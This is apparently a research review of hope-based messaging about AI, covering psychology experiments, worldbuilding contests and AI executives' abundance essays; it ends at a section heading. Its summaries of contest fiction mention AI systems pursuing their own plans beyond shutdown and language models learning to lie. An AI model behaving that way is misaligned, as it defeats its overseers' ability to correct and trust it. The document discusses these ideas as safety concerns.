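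Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine a good future and then think about the present. They see the present as an obstacle to that future and commit to overcoming it. Thinking only about the future, only about the present, or about the present first does not have this effect. Mental contrasting works only when people think they are likely to succeed. In one experiment, Oettingen's group had people give a talk on camera, and the results suggested that mental contrasting gives people the energy they need when their expectations of success are high.

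Warning of an AI catastrophe can make it harder to motivate people by contrasting a good future with the obstacles to it, because those who think disaster is likely may respond to the obstacles by giving up. Bury's findings, however, suggest that hope can accompany effort even when the odds are low. Campaigners could partly avoid the problem by asking people to contrast a smaller goal, such as passing one testing law, with its obstacles, since people may think it more achievable than humanity's survival.

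### Imagining a better society

People may not daydream about a shared future, such as a good future with AI, the way they do about their own exam grades. The sociologist Ruth Levitas proposed that utopias, or visions of an ideal society, can encourage criticism of the present, motivate change, or offer an escape.

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 341 people in the United States and Britain. Those who valued utopian thinking more intended to do more to change society, but were also more drawn to escapist daydreams. They were usually more critical of their society, though not in the sample surveyed a month after the 2016 American election.

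In a later experiment with 201 Americans, most participants wrote about their own ideal society, while a control group did not. The writers were more willing to act for change, for example by volunteering or donating (4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). They were also less satisfied with society (2.61 against 3.18) and less inclined to think it fair. Their interest in escapism hardly differed from the control group's (4.34 against 4.24). The experiment therefore supported the idea that imagining an ideal society encourages criticism and willingness to act, but not escapism. The link with escapism in the surveys may simply mean that imaginative people enjoy both kinds of daydream.

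A second experiment, with 197 Americans, tested mental contrasting. Some participants described only their ideal society, some described it and then the present one, and some described the present one first. One control group wrote about an ordinary day and another about their society as it is. People who began with the ideal were more willing to act than the control groups, whether or not they went on to describe the present, but people who began with the present were not.

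Fernando and colleagues conclude that mental contrasting explains why utopian thinking motivates people. But describing the ideal society alone worked about as well as contrasting it with the real one, unlike in studies of private fantasies. To explain this, the researchers suggest that people asked to imagine an ideal society automatically compare it with the real one. That is plausible, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also wrote their own utopias, and people who read someone else's may not make the comparison unprompted.

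The result on order goes against the usual advice on emotional flow, which is to begin with the threat and end with hope. The comparison is not exact, because an ordinary description of society is much less frightening than a warning of extinction, but the result is still a reason to test messages about AI that open with the good future.

Both experiments measured intentions, and later evidence on action is less encouraging. *What could be?*, a study of different kinds of utopian vision, cites research in which utopian thinking made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but did not change their collective action. A vision may therefore relieve tired campaigners without recruiting anyone new. In *Envisioning Change*, Badaan, Akil and colleagues (2022) tested whether utopian thinking leads to collective action by making people more hopeful for society, more abstract in their thinking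 and less inclined to defend the existing system. They found support for only parts of this model.

### Green cities and robot cities

The experiments on utopian thinking let people choose their own ideal, whereas campaigners have to choose one for their audience. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared a city with clean energy, protected habitats and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty" with a city of material abundance, where computers and robots fulfilled almost every human need and desire. The second is close to the future company leaders describe in their essays about AI.

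In the first experiment, 124 Americans imagined one of the two cities or described an ordinary day. They liked the two cities about equally. The more people liked the green city, the more motivated they were to change society, and the more likely they were to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. People who liked the robot city were no more motivated than people who disliked it, and they thought life there would be less warm than their own.

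To find out why, the second experiment, with 288 people, measured participative efficacy, here the belief that ordinary people can help bring a future about. Participative efficacy was higher for the green city and explained part of the city's effect on how much people strove to protect the environment, especially among those who liked the city. It did not explain intentions to do specific things, such as signing a petition.

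The comparison may still have understated how much the robot city motivated people. Participants in the first experiment could donate to a cancer charity, but the researchers acknowledge that their measures may have missed a wish to support particular new technologies. They also suggest that people tend to think technology will advance anyway and may not expect to live to see such a city. Even so, the experiment suggests that promising AI abundance may not mobilise people, because they can find that future attractive and still see nothing for themselves to do.

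*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) examined which features of an imagined society are associated with support for it now. Across eight studies, 595 people imagined the year 2050 after a change such as success against climate change, legal marijuana or greater power for a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology, values and people's character. Only benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, consistently predicted participants' current attitudes and intentions.

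These were correlations, and people who favour a policy may assume it will make everyone nicer. But the finding fits the reaction to the robot city and suggests that a vision of AI should describe how people would treat one another as well as what the machines could do. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* similarly reports that emphasising benefits such as stronger communities increases support for a sustainable future.

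### A bright climate future and its critics

The experiments on utopias asked people to imagine a future, whereas *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) had people read about one. Each of 382 American adults read one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described floods and disease in 2040 after people had failed to act together. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a 2040 in which burning fossil fuels could be illegal and animals and rivers had legal protection. A third post described the dark future and then the bright one, and a control post was about handwashing. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales.

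| Answer | Dark | Bright | Dark, then bright | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 2.52 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Fear | 3.88 | 2.07 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Arguing against the post | 3.09 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| Ability to imagine a good future | 4.29 | 4.24 | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| Intention to act on climate change | 4.20 | 3.78 | 3.68 | 3.65 |

The posts changed how people felt, but had no statistically significant effect on what they intended to do or how easily they could imagine a good future. The dark post came closest to raising intentions. The bright post made people more hopeful than either post that included a dark future, but not significantly more hopeful than the post about handwashing. The post that followed the dark future with a bright one left people about as hopeful as the dark post alone.

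Before reading anything, participants rated their collective efficacy on climate change, meaning their confidence in joint action. The bright post raised hope above the control group's only among those with above-average collective efficacy. People with lower collective efficacy argued more with all three climate posts, and arguing more was associated with weaker intentions. The dark post's effect through fear was also larger among people with high collective efficacy, at an estimated 0.90 points compared with 0.25 among those with low. Collective efficacy thus seemed to help with both kinds of message.

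Underhill's students raised few objections to a hopeful message, but the message matched what they already believed about their finances. Many people doubt that humanity will stop climate change, and some of Troy and colleagues' readers may have disliked the idea of banning fossil fuels. A hopeful message about AI could meet similar objections from people who distrust AI companies or expect disaster.

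### Conditions for a vision that motivates

These findings suggest three conditions for a motivating vision, but they come from research on students' personal goals, ideal societies and climate change. Researchers have not yet tested the conditions on messages about AI.

- The writer shows the gap between the good future and the present. Describing an ideal society made people less satisfied with their own. This condition would be unnecessary if readers of the vision alone made the comparison for themselves, as Fernando and colleagues think their participants did.
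- The writer names the obstacles. The support for this comes mainly from mental contrasting and private goals. It would backfire if the obstacles convinced readers that success was impossible.
- The writer gives the audience a part. The robot city, which people liked but did not act on, is the main evidence. This condition would be wrong if readers who learned what they could do were no more willing to act.

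Readers also have to want the vision and find it believable, or they will argue with it. The two paragraphs below describe the same good future, but only the second meets the conditions.

> In 2045, doctors can stop Alzheimer's disease before it takes hold, with a treatment that AI helped to find. Nobody on your street has lost a parent to it in years. You work three days a week and spend the others with friends, and your neighbours look after one another's children. AI systems are safe, patient and always ready to help. In the evening you sit in the garden with your mother, who remembers everyone's name.

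> In 2045, doctors could stop Alzheimer's disease before it takes hold with a treatment that AI helped find, and you could sit in the garden with a mother who remembers every name. Today no treatment can stop it, and companies are racing to build AI systems they do not know how to control. Competition gives them little reason to slow down for safety tests. Public pressure helped win car safety laws in the 1960s. You can write to your senator this week to ask for independent testing, and ask two friends to write too.

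The first paragraph is probably more pleasant to read and may be the better piece of imagination. It could pass for an entry in a contest to describe good AI futures, but a reader could finish it feeling that the work is done. The second paragraph describes the good future first, then the present, the obstacle and the reader's part.

If the second paragraph did better in an experiment, researchers wouldn't know which of its extra sentences was responsible. They could find out by varying the gap, the obstacle and the reader's part independently, as Chadwick did with the passages of a climate message, and adding neutral sentences to keep the lengths equal. With about 3,100 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from any one of the three. Since the posts in *Can you picture it?* changed feelings much more than intentions, they should also record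 how many people actually write the letter.

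## Existential hope and contests to describe good AI futures

Since 2022, organisations that fear advanced AI and at least one company that builds it have funded writing, drawings and films about good futures. Some organisers call what they are looking for "existential hope", a phrase from a short philosophy paper that did not use it to mean a feeling.

### What existential hope means

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) wanted a better definition of existential risk. The simplest definition counts only events that end the existence of our descendants. This works for extinction, but not for a case where a totalitarian regime rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The definition counts only the volcano, although the regime did most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced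 the idea of existential risk, also counts the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His definition covers the regime, but it is unclear whether it still does if people have a slight chance of escaping.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

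Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long and flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth 0, and humanity has a 60% chance of flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 60. If a regime takes over and leaves people a 10% chance of escaping and regaining the old odds, the expected value drops to 6 (0.1 × 60). This 90% loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe. If people then lose their last chance of escape, the expected value falls from 6 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If they escape instead, it rises from 6 to 60, which is an existential eucatastrophe. The 10% chance of escape was the existential hope that remained under the regime.

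Under this definition, oddly, there is more room for existential hope about AI when the present odds of a good future are worse. Suppose a breakthrough in controlling advanced AI would raise the chance of a good future to 80%. If the chance is only 5% today, the breakthrough multiplies expected value by 16. If it is already 75%, expected value rises by about 7%, which hardly counts as a eucatastrophe. A cure for Alzheimer's would be welcome, but if it was certain to come anyway, it would add no existential hope.

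Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts the eucatastrophe as a natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asks how useful the concept is in practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a practical use in mind. Some people work to avert particular threats, while others try to make the world robust enough to face whatever comes, and the new terminology gave the second group a name for its goal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also advise saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means, because "existential risk" is jargon. "Existential hope" is jargon too, and people who don't know the term could easily think it describes a mood.

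### The Foresight Institute's programme

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1986 to promote beneficial technology, turned the phrase "existential hope" into a programme. According to *Existential Hope Worldbuilding 1st Place Cities of Orare*, Foresight's podcast page about an early contest winner, the programme collects positive and possible scenarios so that more people commit to a brighter future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the phrase for a probability, whereas Foresight uses it for something closer to a picture of where to go. Toby Ord does not seem to object to the change, since he spoke at *Existential Hope Day*, an event that mapped both risks and possibilities.

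The programme runs a podcast, supports seven fellows a year and has offered $10,000 for the best meme about a good future. Foresight Institute's *Launching the USD10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* says that the common reference points in talk about AI are dystopian, such as *Black Mirror* and the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that turns everything, people included, into paperclips). It asks for equally catchy ones about clean energy or the end of infectious disease.

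The most substantial work on AI from the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that run to 2035. In the first, people build powerful "tool AI" with little ability to act by itself, and get many of the benefits they expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI) without building AGI. The second follows "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many groups develop technology independently and prioritise defences. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Foresight Institute also put milestones from each scenario on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 for the best comments there. Most visions of 2035 don't include predictions that can be checked in this way.

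In spring 2026 the programme opened a $10,000 AI Futures Challenge. Entrants took a free 90-minute online course, then described a world in which AI had gone right. According to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the judges wanted an ambitious future that a reader could still trace back to today, and that was good "without feeling naive".

### The 2022 worldbuilding contest

Foresight made the course with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In July 2026 FLI also announced a $485,000 grant to expand the programme (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026). The two organisations are therefore more partners than independent advocates of the same idea. FLI had run a larger contest of this kind four years earlier.

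Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world in consistent detail, as the makers of *Star Wars* did. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a contest that asked people to do this for Earth in 2045. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* gives the prize purse as up to $100,000, though the listed prizes, from $20,000 for first place to $1,000 for fourth, add up to only $70,000. The organisers explain in FLI's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that larger teams won larger prizes, with double for a team of five. FLI would have paid $140,000 if teams of five had won every prize, but that total is theoretical, and about $100,000 is the right figure to quote.

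Every entry had to obey the same ground rules:

- AGI, which the organisers defined as AI at least as good as a human at every task, has existed for at least five years.
- AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- Humanity has avoided major wars and other worldwide disasters.
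- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people's prospects are good.

The worlds had to be believable and consistent, but not necessarily the most probable. Each team submitted a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in someone's life, and a picture, video or piece of music. Teams also answered 14 questions, nearly all in under 250 words. The first was how the world had kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far". Others were how countries had avoided an AI arms race, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, and which human rights people enjoyed less than in 2022. The question about rights was a good one, because entrants had to admit that even a good future has drawbacks.

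The contest drew 144 teams, totaling 352 people from 44 countries. Judges picked 20 finalists, and the public had a month to comment before the final ranking.

### How two winning worlds made AI safe

Mako Yass, a designer and programmer from Auckland, won first prize with "To Light". In its imagined future, people first solve the problem of AI safety. By 2045, dove-shaped drones hand out a pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life, people can move their minds into sturdier forms, and everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources.

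In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, a podcast episode about this world, Yass starts from the fear that a machine learning system may suddenly begin to pursue its own plans and that nobody could then turn it off. To guard against this, researchers learn to find and decode what an AI system knows, so that they can question it without its realising. A team then reports that a new system predicts humans will die out within 50 years of its release. This shocks governments into forming an alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, whose experts build a safe system together. Virtual reality also makes an arms race harder to run, because people can meet as easily across organisations as within them.

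Yass acknowledges that decoding might be very difficult in systems built on language models, which Yass believes learn to lie before they learn to care what is true. Most of the story is about what would have to happen before the world could build such an alliance, and Yass doubts it could do so yet.

"Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner and two teammates, won a second prize. Wagner summarises it in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In its imagined future, countries first adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, where citizens vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. These reforms speed up economic growth, so rival countries copy them. The governments become wiser, recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for building superintelligence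 safely.

Wagner's summary leaves out a detail that appears in notes on the winners by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Before the agreement, American and Chinese military AI systems provoke each other into a brief clash that sinks a few ships. BlueDot compares the clash's effect to that of a fire alarm. In "Core Central", another second-prize world, a few scares over runaway AI also push countries to cooperate.

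In all three worlds, people make AI safe because they are frightened. Yass's host noted that the researchers' finding works like a piece of dystopian fiction inside a hopeful story. The contest was devoted to hope, and the writers were free to have people act because they had imagined something better, but all three made alarm the deciding factor. These are only three stories, but the people who wrote them had thought hard about what would move governments.

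The stories also give much more detail about politics than about engineering. They explain how countries come to agree, but not how the members of the resulting alliance or accord manage to align the AI, which happens between entries on the timeline.

### Why the organisers think this helps

Anthony Aguirre of FLI compares society to a person, who can get through the day without goals but lives differently when aiming at something. He also compares it to a parent who thinks only about what might kill the children and so never considers what they might enjoy. Anna Yelizarova, who helped run the contest, adds that Hollywood has "bombarded" people with dystopias, and that they would work for the future if they had a better relationship with it.

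In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute gives another reason, about messaging. It argues that if campaigners describe the risks too vividly, people respond to the possibility of disaster regardless of its probability, and may turn against the technology altogether. Telling them that much can be done to reduce the danger gives them no reason to accept any risk, but a concrete good future might. On this theory, hope makes people more tolerant of AI, which conflicts with the aims of campaigners who want the public to demand a halt.

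Loss aversion seems to count against hope appeals. People tend to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, which suggests that warnings should move them more than promises. But this may not hold for AI, because the classic studies used modest gambles with known odds, and nobody knows the odds of extinction or abundance.

Neither FLI nor Foresight appears to have measured how these worlds affect readers. The organisers' published results give the numbers of teams and countries. A survey of readers' hope, perceived risk and willingness to act, with a control group, would have cost a small part of the prize money. In research on utopian thinking, people who wrote about their own ideal society became more willing to act, while people who read a blog post about a bright climate future did not. If that carries over, the contest may have motivated its 352 entrants more than its readers.

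Worldbuilding's influence on ideas is easier to trace than its influence on feelings. At an FLI worldbuilding meeting in 2019, participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must. Aguirre says the idea led to two published papers. It was developed by a few dozen specialists meeting in person and did not need a public audience.

### Later contests

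FLI's next big contest, Superintelligence Imagined, asked for works about danger instead of good futures. In summer 2024 it invited answers to the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" and received more than 180 entries. According to Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the judges liked one so much that FLI added a $20,000 grand prize to the five planned prizes of $10,000. The winner was Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season and argue about how it would behave. Entries did not have to be hopeful, but one judge praised a runner-up, a short story, for being "not all doomy" and having some hope at the end.

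In autumn 2025 a third contest asked for digital media based on *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre that calls for closing "the gates" on AGI and superintelligence. Entries could be videos, games, comics or a plank for a party platform, and had to help spread the essay's ideas and prompt people to act. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* lists 15 main prizes and up to five special prizes of $2,500. One suggested special prize was for a positive vision of a human future with AI that explains how people got there. The 2022 contest had been entirely about such visions.

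FLI's message changed more than its prizes did. In 2022 its contest required entrants to describe a world where AGI had existed for years and life was good. Three years later, FLI was paying people to argue against building AGI. The two messages are compatible if a good future is one with limited AI, which is roughly Foresight's tool AI scenario. But a reader who liked the 2022 worlds would have learned to look forward to the AGI that FLI now wanted to prevent.

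The richest of these contests is the $3.5 million Future Vision XPRIZE for optimistic science fiction, which Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, announced in March 2026. Filmmakers submit a three-minute trailer or short film. Five finalists get $100,000 each, and the winner also gets $2.5 million to make a feature film. In *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Diamandis asked why anyone would want to live in the future if films only ever showed it as grim, and named *Star Trek* as the model. Google and the investor Cathie Wood are backers. The films may celebrate AI, but an AI may not write and make one without a human in charge.

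| Contest | Organiser and money | What entrants made | Purpose | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | FLI | A good 2045 with AGI, and its history | Give people something to aim for | About $100,000 |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | FLI | Explanations of superintelligence and its dangers | Warn new audiences | $70,000 |
| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | FLI | Media based on one essay | Win support for limits on AI | Over $100,000 |
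| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | Foresight, whose programme has FLI funding | A good future with AI and a path to it | Bring in newcomers | $10,000 |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | XPRIZE, with Google and others | Optimistic short films and trailers | Counter dystopian films | $3.5 million |

Google sells AI, so it benefits when the public pictures AI as a friendly crew member. That doesn't make the films dishonest, and Diamandis may well be right that audiences lack alternatives to *The Terminator*. But FLI's 2022 rules required entrants to explain how people had kept AI under control, while the announced XPRIZE brief requires only positive visions, so a filmmaker can leave out both the danger and the work of avoiding it. Such a film might make viewers like AI more, but it would be a poor way to persuade them that AI should be regulated.

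### Reasoning backward from a good outcome

Contest entrants invent both a good future and the history that leads to it, whereas participants in backcasting are given a good future and work out how people could have reached it. Backcasting also differs from forecasting, which predicts what will probably happen and can leave people feeling like spectators.

Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe a one-day workshop that the research organisation RAND held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, and each received a scenario of human flourishing in 2045. The groups imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how, to everyone's surprise, AI had made this possible. They had to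 work out what people had done between 2025 and 2030, and what had helped or got in the way. A journalist who covers AI interviewed them as if the book had just come out. After a lunchtime session on how earlier societies had coped with electricity, job losses and monopolies, they revised their histories.

In "Rising Choir", a scenario from a Foresight contest, an AI tool combines the opinions of billions of people so that they can decide directly on anything from a drinking fountain to a treaty, and robots have made the world economy 20 times larger. One group of participants spent much of the morning criticizing this scenario. They doubted that technology would raise productivity so much, which was reasonable, since the economy would have to grow about 15% a year from 2024. The other group, which discussed a different scenario, asked who would be happy with its ten-hour working week, since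 some people get satisfaction and status from their jobs.

In the afternoon both groups thought more broadly, about institutions, government expertise and how to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Lempert and colleagues credit the historical cases for this, but they had no comparison group or formal evaluation, and participants might have relaxed as the day went on anyway. They recommend letting people write their own scenarios next time. They excluded extinction and other doomsday risks from the start, and in the "Rising Choir" scenario regulation and technical limits have prevented AGI. The workshop was a reasonable way to find policies on monopoly and regulation, but it couldn't produce any for preventing an AI catastrophe.

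### Objections and replies

Critics say that plausible good worlds assume the hard problem away. When FLI announced its ground rules on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, several readers replied that no plausible story could satisfy the rules. One wrote that AGI would lead to superintelligence within a couple of years, after which nothing as familiar as a balance of power between Washington and Beijing would survive. Another feared that such stories would teach readers false assumptions. In the podcast's Kenyan world, for example, human-like digital people dislike improving themselves and may have a fixed maximum speed. *FLI podcast series Imagine A World* says the story needs these limits to avoid a runaway explosion.

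An organiser answered that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and that a fast transition was not guaranteed. At the time, Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that more than five years would pass between AGI and superintelligence. FLI also added a note explaining that the rules were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars and catastrophes. This is a good defence of the exercise for entrants such as Yass, who entered because people were calling the task impossible. It is a weaker defence of the results, because readers see only a world where everything has already gone well, and 250 words leaves little room to explain how anyone controlled AGI.

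It is also doubtful that many members of the public read or hear about these worlds. One podcast site showed 78 plays for the episode on "To Light" and 64 for the one on "Core Central", while some of FLI's other episodes there had more than 4,000. Those figures exclude listeners on Apple and Spotify, but the gap is large. Even a motivated reader, the writer of BlueDot Impact's notes, gave up trying to understand the "Core" in "Core Central" and found the whole exercise less helpful than expected. Good futures are hard to dramatise, and Yass solved this by focusing the drama on the few people who refuse the pill.

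The organisers planned to pass the entries to screenwriters and policy staff, so they could reply that they never relied on the public reading them. "Rising Choir" did reach two former members of Congress. Foresight's course is meant for newcomers, as elte explains in *elteerkers's Quick takes*. The 2025 contest judged how entrants planned to reach an audience and offered $500 grants to help. The XPRIZE may do better still, since a feature film can reach people who would never read a timeline.

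The hardest objection to answer is that one group's good future is another's loss. In "Core Central", the clearest example, seven Cambridge researchers imagined a supercomputer beneath Antarctica that oversees regional AI systems across almost the whole world. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a UN agency that makes the supercomputer consider many cultures' values. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode on "Core Central" says this arrangement eventually moves the world "beyond" nation states and asks whether people want that, though many voters would not. In "To Light", people who refuse the life-extending pill may live as they wish, but Yass calls their decision terrible and has everyone else try to change their minds.

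The Future of Life Institute endorses none of the worlds. Its *New Imagine a World Podcast Trailer* tells listeners that they might love some and not choose to inhabit others, and asks what they would prefer. Lempert and colleagues argue that people who disagree about the ideal future can still find policies for the next few years that suit many of their ideals. That is enough for a discussion, but a campaigner has to choose, because one message can't ask voters to write to their senator about eight different futures. The safest choice is probably a modest future that people with different ideals could share, such as one in which voters can still change their minds about AI.

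## Essays by AI company leaders about abundance

Since 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have all published essays about abundance, describing the prosperity and discoveries that advanced AI could bring. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes a genre of manifestos in which executives position their company in the field and argue for a future that suits it.

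These essays can reach far more people than the contest worlds did. Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" had nearly 600,000 readers, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). But the essays seldom give readers a specific action to take, which a hope appeal must do.

### What Altman and Zuckerberg promise

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things their grandparents would have thought were magic. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* lists personal AI assistants, customised education, better healthcare and, eventually, scientific discoveries made by AI alone. Altman thought superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", which would be between 2030 and 2038 if he meant 2,000 to 5,000 days. He stressed the danger that, without enough chips and energy,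 countries would fight wars over AI and it would mostly serve the rich. His solution was to build more infrastructure, which is a task for companies like his rather than for the reader.

Altman made more specific predictions in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025). He expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026, robots to work in the physical world in 2027, and intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He also said that much would stay the same, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

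Altman does warn that whole classes of jobs will go and that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. His plan is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The AI industry would do most of this. Meanwhile, he wants the world to start discussing the limits on how people use AI, which is the only part of the plan a reader could join, though he doesn't say how. He closes by wishing that "we" get through superintelligence smoothly and uneventfully.

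In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025, Zuckerberg makes a more personal promise of AI that helps each person reach their goals, have adventures and be a better friend. He doesn't suggest anything readers could do to help bring this about. He gives no date, though he says superintelligence is "in sight" and the rest of the decade will probably be decisive. He spends two sentences on safety, acknowledging "novel safety concerns" and saying that Meta will need to be rigorous about them and careful about which models it makes open source.

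Zuckerberg expanded this argument to about 6,500 words in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. Six of his promises begin with "Everyone will". For example, he promises that everyone will have an agent that works for them around the clock and a tutor with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience. Participants in the Engagious groups did not believe a very similar claim about tutors. He emphasises the danger that a few institutions will control superintelligence, and is surprised that so many people who develop AI talk about doom.

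Unlike the 2025 letter, this essay came with commitments. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta will publish the weights of two models so anyone can download and run them, and will give its independent board the power to approve safety criteria for new releases. It will also start a $1 billion fund for the communities where it works. These are all tasks for Meta, but Zuckerberg might reply that readers can make the world safer by becoming users, because he thinks safety comes from a balance of power in which everyone has superintelligence.

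### Why Amodei wrote about benefits

Amodei had a reputation for gloom, and he explains why he decided to write something hopeful. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, first gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had talked mostly about risk:

- Market forces will bring about AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks.
- AI companies that talk about wonderful benefits can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the downsides.
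- He dislikes the way many AI leaders talk about the future, like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the claims less seriously, and puts most of them off.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need something to fight for, an outcome good enough to make them put aside their squabbles. "Fear is one kind of motivator," he writes, but people need hope as well. He cites no research for this claim, and the climate experiments support it only weakly.

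Amodei's point about market forces also makes it harder to appeal to hope. If the cures are coming whatever anyone does, readers can be glad about them but can't hope for them in the Penn State researchers' sense. Amodei avoids this problem by presenting the risks as the only obstacle to a good future, which leaves the outcome uncertain and gives people a reason to act.

He bases his promises on "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he describes the five to ten years after it arrives. He acknowledges that experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and physics constrain what even this much intelligence could do. For each field, he asks how much extra intelligence would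 help within those limits.

He thinks it would help a lot in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of progress. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible, which suggests that talent is the bottleneck. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biologists would get through 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

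From this he predicts that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. This is his weakest argument because, as he admits, much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

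In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei becomes less confident as the essay goes on. For poor countries he offers a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would need the whole decade. He sees no strong reason to think AI will help peace and democracy by default, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He says he has no clear answer to how people will earn a living once AI can do everything.

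Bury's distinction between hope and optimism fits Amodei's essay well. Amodei is most optimistic about health, where he needs least from his readers. He calls for struggle and sacrifice on democracy, where the odds are worst and readers can hope without being optimistic. But his strategy there is for a coalition of democracies to gain a military lead through AI and then share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Readers who don't want that world won't hope for it, and he concedes that not everyone will accept the political choices in his vision.

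| Essay | Good promised | When | What could go wrong | Who must act | Reader's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age*, 2024 | Shared prosperity and AI help for everyone | Next couple of decades | Scarce AI that mostly serves the rich | Builders of infrastructure | None |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | Cures, longer lives, less poverty | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Inequality, autocracy, loss of work | Companies, governments, "everyone" | Fight for the outcome, by no stated means |
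| *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | 2030s | Misalignment, lost jobs, concentrated control | The AI industry | Join a conversation about limits |
| *Personal Superintelligence*, 2025 | An AI that serves each person's goals | No date | Safety concerns, AI that replaces people | Meta | None |
| *The Future is for Everyone*, 2026 | Agents, tutors, tools and cures for all | Next few years | A few institutions control AI | Meta | Use the tools |

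### Amodei's second essay, about danger

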